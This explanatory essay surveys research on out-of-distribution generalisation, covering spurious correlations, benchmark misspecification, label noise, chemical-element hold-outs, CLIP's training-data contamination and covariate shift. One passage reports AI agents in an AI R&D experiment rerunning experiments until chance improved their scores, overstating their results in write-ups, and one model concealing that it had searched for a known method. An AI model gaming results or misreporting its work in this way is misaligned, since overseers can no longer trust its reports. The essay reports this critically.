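If several pneumonia classifiers relied to different degrees on the metal token identifying the hospital, those that relied on it more would do better at the training hospitals and worse elsewhere. Their points on the scatter plot would slope downwards, but in most benchmarks the points slope upwards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that researchers have often taken this as evidence that features which improve accuracy on familiar data but reduce it elsewhere are uncommon in practice. A defender of biased data could go further and advise developers to improve accuracy on the data they have and expect accuracy on unfamiliar data to rise with it.

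Even if every benchmark is a good one, the line can slope upward when every model has learned the same shortcut, because the slope depends on differences between models. If all the classifiers relied on the token to about the same extent, their scores at new hospitals would all be lower, and the line would move down without tilting. A developer can use an upward slope to choose among the available models, but even the best of them may do badly at new hospitals.

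### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers also have to refit the line for each new source of data. Its slope was 0.768 for CIFAR-10.2 but 0.952 for the satellite images. Refitting requires labelled examples from the new source, which developers often lack.

Baek and colleagues avoided this problem for neural networks by replacing accuracy with *agreement*, the share of examples on which two networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. Measuring agreement requires no labels. They plotted each pair's agreement on unfamiliar data against its agreement on familiar data. Whenever the networks' accuracies fell on a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit a line to the agreements, measure a network's accuracy on familiar data, and use the line to estimate its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

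For the satellite images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, against 0.952 and −0.163 for the accuracy line. If a network scores 60% on familiar images, the agreement line predicts 54.8% on the new ones and the accuracy line predicts 53.1%. On datasets where the relation held, Baek and colleagues' full method had an average error of at most two points. On the tumour slides, where accuracy did not follow a line ($R^2 = 0.263$), agreement did not follow one either ($R^2 = 0.226$). A developer can check agreement without labels, and so can detect this kind of failure before relying on the prediction. For models other than neural networks, such as random forests, the two lines did not match.

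Two networks that have learned the same shortcut will give the same wrong answers, so their agreement can stay high while their accuracy falls. The close match between the lines suggests that this did not happen much in the tests Baek and colleagues used, but those were mostly remade test sets, artificial corruptions and satellite images.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance without labels, including agreement, on 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. The methods did well on artificially corrupted pictures, on which earlier papers had mostly evaluated them, but generally failed on natural shifts. Only four of the 29 test sets consist of corrupted pictures. CelebA, one of the others, is a collection of faces in which the training pictures mostly show blond women and dark-haired men, and the test pictures mostly show blond men.

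CelebA illustrates why a spurious correlation might defeat such methods. One of the ten methods learns a threshold for the model's confidence and predicts that accuracy will equal the share of new examples above it. A network that predicts hair colour partly from sex could label a blond man as dark-haired with high confidence, and the method would then count the mistake as a success. But the benchmark's overall finding also covers changes of camera, style and background, so it does not measure how much of the failure comes from spurious correlations.

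### Tests in which the shortcut still works

A shortcut lowers a model's accuracy only on new data where the shortcut doesn't work. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tubes. Doctors at other hospitals insert tubes for the same reason, so the model could easily score well on another hospital's archive. It would be most likely to fail on the patients it could help, those whose collapsed lung nobody had noticed yet.

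In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks are *misspecified*, meaning that a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In a shorter, earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) state one such condition: the link between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the new data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

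A small model makes "far enough" concrete. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and give each example two features,

$$z = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad s = m\,y + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal noise. Here $z$ might be a sign of collapse in the lung itself and $s$ the visibility of a tube. The link between $z$ and the label never changes. The strength $m$ of the other link is 1 in training and may differ in the test. The best classifier for the training data adds the two features together and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+m)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, whereas a classifier that uses only $z$ always has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$.

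| Strength of the spurious link in the test ($m$) | Classifier using both features | Classifier using only $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The link between the shortcut and the label can lose more than half its strength before a classifier would do better to ignore it. With $m = 0.7$, the classifier that uses both features loses almost four points of accuracy but still outperforms the one that ignores the shortcut. Accuracy can therefore drop on a test where using the shortcut still helps, so a benchmark such as WILDS, which includes only shifts that cause large drops, doesn't necessarily test for harmful shortcuts.

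*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports the same contrast in simulated data. Linear regression on all the features beat regression on the causal feature alone when the non-causal links stayed as they were in training, but did worse when those links reversed. The paper adds that such links changed little in the real datasets an earlier study had used to compare the two approaches.

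Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They argue that such datasets cannot measure robustness to spurious correlations. If so, this would help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found so little benefit from specialised methods. Many of these methods try to make a model ignore features whose link to the label is unstable, which brings no benefit on a test where those features remain useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because the link between colour and label in Colored MNIST does change, yet invariant risk minimisation beat plain training there only when tuned on the test domain.

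One could also object to calling a benchmark with an upward line "misspecified", because the line may accurately reflect the world. If hospitals resemble one another in the ways that matter, a model that uses every available correlation is the right one to install. The objection has force when the test data are a fair sample of the places where people will use the model, but researchers seldom choose benchmarks that way. They take whatever domains are available, and four photograph collections or five hospitals contain few opportunities for a correlation to reverse. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events outside the researchers' control, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations.

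### Searching for the examples that better models get wrong

The argument so far treats a test set as all of one kind, with its shortcuts either intact or broken. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues examined the possibility that a single test set contains both. Their method, OODSelect, searches the unfamiliar data for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It works as follows:

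1. Train a large number of varied models on the familiar data. The number ranged from 710 for a dataset of online comments to 4,200 for VLCS.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy, apply the probit transform, and record in a table which unfamiliar examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Divide the models at random, with 60% for finding the subset, 20% for choosing among versions of the search and 20% for the final measurement.
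4. Fix the size $S$ of the subset and give every unfamiliar example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise
$$\text{corr}\big(a_{\text{in}},\, a_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$
where $a_{\text{out}}^{\,s}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples, also on the probit scale. The correlation runs across models, and the penalty keeps the total weight close to $S$.
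5. Compute the correlation on the selected examples for the final 20% of models, then repeat the search for other sizes.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues regard a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

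| Unfamiliar data | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
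| VLCS photographs | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camera-trap animals | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray result is the most striking. The models were trained on four collections to distinguish X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one, then tested on a fifth. A chart shows a correlation of 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the selected 55,000, but the appendix gives −0.46 for that subset, which is the figure used in the table. The reversal is much clearer in smaller subsets, at −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000, and disappears by 60,000.

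On a subset of 1,000 wildlife pictures, the correlation was −0.77. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The pictures left out tended to resemble the training data, for instance by showing a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. The PACS result is weak because it concerns 6% of the sketches and the order of the models does not reverse.

A correlation can be strongly positive overall but negative on three quarters of the images when the models differ more on the remaining quarter. Suppose model X scores 80% on familiar data and model Y 90%. On 77% of the unfamiliar images X scores 74% and Y 72%, but on the other 23% X scores 60% and Y 90%. Y then scores higher overall, 76.1% to X's 70.8%, even though it is slightly worse for most of the patients.

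### Would any chosen subset reverse?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the negative correlation on models that had played no part in the search for it. This is their main defence against the objection that such a search will find a negative correlation by chance, since with thousands of models and tens of thousands of images, the weaker models will happen to do better on some images. If the reversal came from quirks of the first models, it should have disappeared on the new ones.

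A random division could still put close relatives, such as two sizes of the same network, on both sides. The researchers therefore repeated the X-ray search with whole families of networks confined to one side or the other. The reversal became weaker but did not go away. They also compared their subsets with random ones and with the images that the most models got wrong. For the X-rays, the correlations were:

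| Size of subset | OODSelect | Random images | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Random subsets behave like the full set. The hardest images account for some of the reversal in moderate-sized subsets, which the paper plays down, but for none of it in large ones. Difficulty matters more on the slides from hospital 5, where selecting the 5,000 slides most often misclassified gave a correlation of −0.44, about as strong a reversal as OODSelect's −0.43.

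The paper also reports that using rank correlation does not change its conclusions. This is true for the X-rays, the comments and the wildlife, but at hospital 5 the rank correlation on the 60,000 selected slides is positive, so the negative figure there probably depends on a few unusual models.

Given these controls, the X-ray reversal is unlikely to be an accident of the search, but it is much less clear what the 55,000 selected images have in common. In the selected set, 68% were labelled with miscellaneous conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. The mix of sexes and races also differed. These differences are too small to identify a recognisable kind of patient. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what set the selected photographs apart, but the answers were inconsistent.

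The size of a subset also doesn't measure how many images the better models get wrong more often. An image that every model classifies correctly raises every model's score by the same amount and has almost no effect on the correlation, so OODSelect can fill a large subset with such images. The 55,000 X-rays may include a great many on which all the models perform alike and a smaller number on which better models do worse. Correlation also ignores how far apart the models' scores are, so a figure of −0.99 could describe models that differ by 20 points or by one.

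Mistakes in the labels could produce the same pattern. When a label is wrong, an accurate model will usually be marked wrong, whereas a poor model will sometimes match the label by luck. The same would be true of new models. However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets, and among those models the correlation on the selected X-rays was +0.94. If wrong labels caused most of the reversal, it should have appeared in these models too. It seems to depend on what the other models learned from their training data, as one would expect from a spurious correlation. The researchers warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if the public datasets were in their training data.

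The evidence supports the claim in the paper's published abstract that the upward line "can be" an artefact of pooling different kinds of example. An earlier version used "is often" instead. The experiments cover seven test sets from six datasets, and the reversal is both large and robust in perhaps two of them.

### Wrong labels can tilt the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data across a whole test set, not just a selected subset. They trained over 400 networks with different designs and settings on satellite images in which the type of object was linked to the region of the world. Each training label had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The test images came from the ordinary version of the dataset, without the added link.

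Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. With clean labels, the correlation was positive, despite the link to region. It was also positive, but weaker, when the labels were noisy and the networks had not fitted them all, for example because training stopped early. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the correlation was positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates.

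The explanation is that nothing relevant in a picture accounts for a wrong label. To fit it, a network has to use irrelevant details that happen to distinguish that picture from the others. Such details may do little harm on familiar data, but when they change in a new setting the network's answers change with them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier that adds up weighted features. Suppose it uses $k$ irrelevant features, and a shift alters only those. Under certain conditions, the probability that the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least

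$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are the sizes of the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift, and $C$ is the highest total score that the classifier gives any example. If all the weights are 1, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 5$, the classifier gets at least 46% of answers wrong with 20 irrelevant features and at least 94% wrong with 40.

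More data does not always improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model that fits them picks up more irrelevant features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, adding noisy data raised accuracy on the familiar distribution and lowered it on the shifted one, so a developer who tracked only familiar-data accuracy would have missed the decline.

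A 50% error rate is extreme, and a developer can avoid fitting every label, so the result does not predict how ordinary models will behave. It matters here because the spurious link did not reverse the line when the labels were clean, and the researchers found evidence that noisy labels did not reverse it without the spurious link. A developer who tests for these two biases one at a time could pass a model that fails when both are present.

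### What an average score guarantees

An average out-of-distribution score is a sound estimate of how often a model will be right on data with the same mixture of cases as the test. It also limits how high the model's error rate can be on any group in the test. If the overall error rate is $e$ and a group makes up a share $g$ of the test, the group's error rate cannot exceed $e/g$, because otherwise its errors alone would exceed the total.

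Suppose the clinic's model is right for 95% of the patients at an outside hospital. Its accuracy must then be at least 75% for any group that makes up 20% of those patients. For a group that makes up 10%, the minimum falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. For a group that makes up 5%, the model could be wrong about every patient. These limits ignore sampling error, and they apply to every group in the test, even those nobody has identified. There is no minimum for group C, because the test included none of its patients.

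## Tests that look new but lie inside the training data

Suppose the clinic sets aside the records of every patient born in March, trains its model on the rest and tests it on the March patients. This test is no harder than a random split, since people born in March get the same diseases as people born in April, yet it counts as out-of-distribution by the usual recipe because no March patient appeared in training. A split by hospital, drawing style or chemical element looks more demanding, but it may also be no harder than a random one, depending on what else is in the training data and how the model represents that data.

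### Measuring coverage

A trained network converts each input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its *representation* or *embedding*, and inputs that the network treats alike end up close together. Researchers can therefore check whether a test example $t$ is new to the model by looking for training examples near $\phi(t)$. One measure is the similarity of the nearest training example,

$$s(t) = \max_{x \in D} \frac{\phi(t)\cdot\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(t)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert},$$

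where $D$ is the training set and a value of 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction. Another is a *kernel density estimate*, which puts a small bell curve $K$ on each of the $n$ training examples and adds up their heights at the test example:

$$\hat p(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\phi(t)-\phi(x_i)\big).$$

A low value means that the training set has little in that neighbourhood.

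Both measures are practical approximations of overlap, but they use only the inputs, so they can't detect a change in how labels relate to inputs. They also depend on the representation. If a network represents two groups similarly and only one was in its training data, the other will look well covered too.

### Leaving out a chemical element

The most thorough use of such a check comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 tests, mostly of how well models predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when its elements combine. For each test, they trained models on the materials without a certain trait and tested them on the materials with it. The trait could be an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or one of three kinds of crystal symmetry. They skipped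 any trait shared by fewer than 200 materials.

Li and colleagues compared five models using three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations: JARVIS with 76,000 entries, the Materials Project with 146,000 and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) with about a million. Two of the models, random forest and XGBoost, are collections of decision trees that work from hand-made descriptions of each material. The third is a neural network that takes in the electron density. The fourth, ALIGNN, is a graph network, which represents a crystal as atoms joined by bonds. The fifth, LLM-Prop, is a language model that reads a written description of the crystal. Training LLM-Prop took a lot of computation, so they ran it on only some of the tests.

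They scored predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average $\bar y$, and negative for anything worse. On a random split of the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored 0.996. When they left out one element at a time, it still scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and the much simpler XGBoost did so for 68%. Leaving out a crystal symmetry was easier still, with ALIGNN above 0.95 on every "space group" (the finest of the three symmetry classes). A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves close relatives of them in the training set.

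The failures were mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with $R^2$ below zero for the first two. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, although its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. A constant overestimate can lower $R^2$ without lowering the correlation. For example, if every prediction were too high by exactly one standard deviation of the true values, the correlation would be 1 and $R^2$ would be 0. A chemist could still use such a model to rank oxygen compounds, but not to estimate how stable each one is.

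Li and colleagues could not fully explain why these elements are hard to predict. The amount of training data left after the removal hardly mattered. Being at the edge of the periodic table doesn't explain it either, since the model had no trouble with caesium and bismuth, which are near the corners. To narrow down the cause, they trained a second model to correct the first one's errors and looked at which features it relied on. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the corrections came mainly from chemical composition and much less from crystal structure. They conclude that composition relates to energy so differently in these compounds that a model trained on the rest of the table predicts them poorly.

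To measure coverage, they then used UMAP, a method for flattening many-dimensional data, to project the materials' representations onto a plane, and estimated the density of training data at each test material.

| Withheld from training | Database | Share of test materials in well-covered regions |
|---|---|---|
| Every element in the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
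| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

When oxygen was left out of training, $R^2$ was close to 0 for the oxygen compounds outside the covered region and above 0.9 for those inside it. A test based on a label such as "contains oxygen" therefore mixes some easy cases with many hard ones. The density measure is rough, because a flat map discards information and the researchers had to choose the threshold. Density predicted the average error much better than it predicted the error on any one material.

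The second row of the table bears on an earlier claim that large neural networks have an emergent ability to succeed on materials with five or more elements after training on simpler ones. Li and colleagues found that ALIGNN's error on those materials was lower than its error on ordinary held-out data, which is evidence against the idea that the model was extrapolating.

### More data helps only inside the covered region

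The distinction also affects what a developer should do about a bad result. As Li and colleagues enlarged the training set, ALIGNN's error on materials with five or more elements fell steadily, as it did on ordinary test data. When they left out fluorine, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples made a poor result worse. When they left hydrogen out of OQMD, the error rose about fivefold between 10,000 and a million examples. A model trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials made errors centred near zero, but adding data shifted the errors upwards and spread them out. The extra data improved predictions for the kinds of materials in the training set but made predictions for the excluded materials more biased. Longer training had similar effects.

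Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, found the same plateau in a smaller problem, predicting the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal. Their 1,670 examples came from only 250 crystals, so a random split often put nearly identical sites from one crystal in both the training and test sets. Leaving out a whole element gave about 2.5 times the error of a random split, and more data did not reduce that error, although it did help with new structures and new compositions. Leaving out an element was therefore a harder test here than for most of the Materials Project, where it was easy. Witman and Schindler's dataset covered only 18 elements, so a missing one may have had few chemically similar elements left in the training data. Whether this kind of test measures interpolation or extrapolation can depend on the dataset.

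### Why the encoding of an element matters

It is odd at first sight that a model can predict anything about an element it has never met. Whether it can depends on how the data describe elements. Take a simple model that predicts energy from the share $x_e$ of each element $e$ in a compound:

$$\hat y = \sum_e w_e x_e.$$

*One-hot encoding* gives each element its own slot. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient of the squared error, which for iron is $2(\hat y - y)\,x_{\text{Fe}}$. If no training compound contains iron, $x_{\text{Fe}}$ is always zero, so the gradient is also zero and $w_{\text{Fe}}$ keeps its arbitrary initial value. The model's prediction for an iron compound then depends on that value.

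Now describe each element by properties, such as its row, its column and its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons). If $p_{ek}$ is the value of property $k$ for element $e$, the model becomes

$$\hat y = \sum_k v_k \sum_e x_e\,p_{ek}.$$

Every compound in the training set now helps to fit every $v_k$, and iron gets the weight $\sum_k v_k\,p_{\text{Fe},k}$ even though no training compound contains it. Iron is between manganese and cobalt in the periodic table, and its electronegativity, 1.83, is between theirs (1.55 and 1.88). In this description, an iron compound therefore falls among the training compounds.

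Li and colleagues tested this on about 1,200 materials made only from the six neighbouring metals from chromium to copper. XGBoost with property descriptions scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the left-out metal, against 0.93 on a random split. It scored best on iron, which is inside the row, and worst on copper, which is at the end. LLM-Prop, which treats an element as ordinary text, did well on random splits. It did much better on new structures than on new elements, where it was usually the worst of the five models. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because it lacks information about how similar elements are, and the contrast between structures and elements supports their explanation.

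The training data contain no iron, so property encoding still relies on the assumption that iron behaves like its neighbours. The model succeeds because chemistry happens to vary fairly smoothly along that row. Predictions failed for hydrogen and fluorine, even though they had property descriptions too.

### Pretrained models and domains that are not really hidden

A language model trained on enough chemistry could learn that iron resembles cobalt, so "Fe" would no longer be an arbitrary token. Iron would then not be new to the model, even if it were removed from the final training set. The same problem affects most tests of *pretrained* models, which learn from a huge general collection before anyone adapts them to a task.

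CLIP is the best-studied case. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and it classifies a picture by finding the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog". It became known for doing well on sketches and paintings, where models trained on ImageNet do badly. Sketches are out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet, which is a collection of photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training data came from.

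In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared test images with LAION-400M, the training set of an open version of CLIP. About 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION, against 0.04% in ImageNet. Accuracy was as high as 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the training data and 35% on those whose closest training images were least similar.

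Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted every training picture that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was, about 8.3 million out of 201 million, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP's effective robustness was still about 30 points. They concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's success and that the scale and diversity of its data matter more.

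A year later, a team with several of the same members weakened that conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test examples, from *domain contamination*, where they contain other examples of the same kind. The earlier experiment had removed close matches to the test sketches but left millions of other drawings in the training data, so a model could still learn from them what drawings look like.

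To remove the domain itself, they labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, "renditions" (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on cleaned versions of standard test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
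| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The photographs-only set also lacks the ambiguous pictures in the random sample, but in the middle row, putting renditions back without the ambiguous pictures was enough to restore the score. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so there is no sign that a larger training set alone would close the gap.

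The researchers go a little far in using the phrase "merely creates the illusion" for CLIP's apparent generalisation. An accuracy of 17.8% across hundreds of categories is well above chance, so the model does apply some of what it learned from photographs to drawings. But the researchers set their photograph filter to be right 98% of the time on their validation pictures. If it was equally accurate on the full set, about a million of the 57 million images were not photographs, and a model that had seen no drawings might score even lower.

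### Sorting test pictures by what pretraining taught

Most developers can't retrain CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) instead scored the pictures in five DomainBed datasets by how well CLIP already matched them to their correct labels. The score is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the picture and the label before any further training. They discarded the lowest-scoring pictures, many of which had wrong labels, and the highest-scoring, which often had the label written in them. They called the rest "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored below.

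They then adapted CLIP to the visible domains with a range of methods and tested it on the hidden one. CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, averaged 84.7% on the in-pretraining pictures and 57.1% on the others, compared with 71.1% and 47.0% for plain training. Similarity to the nearest training picture predicted success only weakly, which suggests that having similar pictures in the training data matters less than having learned the right label for them.

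The drop of nearly 28 points overstates the effect of pretraining, because the out-of-pretraining pictures are also harder. Even a model trained with examples from the hidden domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. CLIPood scored 6 points below that model on the pictures CLIP matched well to their labels, and 19 points below it on the rest. Much of the gap comes from one dataset of camera-trap animals, without which the differences are 0.4 and 7.6 points. The split is also partly circular, because "out-of-pretraining" means only that CLIP matched a picture poorly to its label. Nobody checked whether the picture's domain was absent from CLIP's training data. The result is good evidence that adaptation adds little where pretraining failed, but weaker evidence about truly new domains.

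*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tries to create such domains by using unlearning to make CLIP forget some of its training data. This takes much less compute than retraining, but anything CLIP still retains from that data weakens the test.

### Testing on what did not exist yet

Forecasting tournaments rule out memorised answers by testing only on later events. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) took the same approach to compare thirteen forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, on series such as hourly weather, electricity use and exchange rates. All the test observations date from 2026, after every model had been released. Pretrained models won on five of the seven groups of series. Theta, a classical method, ranked first on electricity, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from repeating last week's values.

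The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. That model belongs to the TimesFM family, whose developers say Wikipedia page views make up most of its pretraining data. TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above a rival family, Chronos, on the Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places above it on everything else. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that testing on later data rules out memorisation but not familiarity with the domain, since page views in 2026 behave much like those in earlier years.

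They argue that the series' properties can't explain the pattern, because both families of models forecast the same series. But Wikipedia's series have many sudden bursts, and TimesFM's design might suit such series better. On monthly page views, the newest Chronos model matched TimesFM, a result that fits neither explanation especially well.

A harder test is to withhold an idea from the model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

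On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look stronger and more original than they were.

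By the time Epoch AI had finished, newer models were available whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model with a partial reconstruction of the published method. It did not mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. A reader who knew only the score might have taken it for a discovery. The comparison can't isolate the effect of having seen the answer, because Astra was also a more capable model and this was a single task. None of the newer models matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

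### The case for wide coverage

None of this makes a model less useful. Someone who needs software to recognise drawings should want drawings in the training data, whether or not the result counts as generalisation. In the 2024 CLIP experiments, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Models that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Pretrained forecasters also came out ahead on weather and air quality, so their advantage isn't confined to Wikipedia. A chemist who wants the energy of a new magnesium compound gains as much from a good interpolation as from an extrapolation.

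This is a strong argument for collecting broad data, and I think it answers the complaint that models like CLIP are somehow cheating.

A score of 39.6% on drawings fairly estimates how well a model trained on a random sample of the web handles drawings, but it doesn't show that the model generalises beyond its training data, as the test was meant to. For a user whose pictures resemble nothing on the web, the 17.8% is more relevant. To get that figure, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to train a second model with the whole domain removed from its data, which they could do in several days on one machine. Doing the same for the largest commercial models would be prohibitively expensive, and outsiders don't have the training data to filter.

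## Why skewed proportions need not spoil a model

In the CLIP experiments, drawings and other renditions made up less than a quarter of the mixed training set, and the model scored about as well on them as on photographs. A model can therefore do well on a kind of input that is scarce in its training data.

Suppose that among the clinic's patients with a certain blood result, 10% of group A and 40% of group B have the disease. A model that takes the group into account estimates each group's rate from that group's records. Replacing some of B's records with more of A's would make the estimate for A more precise and the estimate for B less precise, but it would not bias either.

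### When ordinary training finds the right answer

A typical classifier gives each possible label $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples, a method statisticians call *maximum likelihood*. Suppose the model class is rich enough that some setting $\theta^*$ gives the true probabilities. Then at any single input $x$,

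$$\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, so no setting can have a lower expected loss than $\theta^*$ at any input, as Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides from Columbia University. Because this holds at every input, however common each input is, $\theta^*$ has the lowest risk under the training distribution $P$, the distribution in use $Q$, and any other mix of inputs.

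Another setting can fit $P$ as well as $\theta^*$ does only if it gives the same probabilities for every input $P$ can produce. If overlap holds, those include every input the model will receive in use, so the other setting is correct for those inputs too.

Statisticians call this situation *well-specified covariate shift*. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave the first analysis of it, and found that as the data grow, no way of weighting the examples improves on ordinary training. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to limited data and to every possible method. With $n$ training examples, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they bound the extra risk of the trained model $\hat\theta$ by

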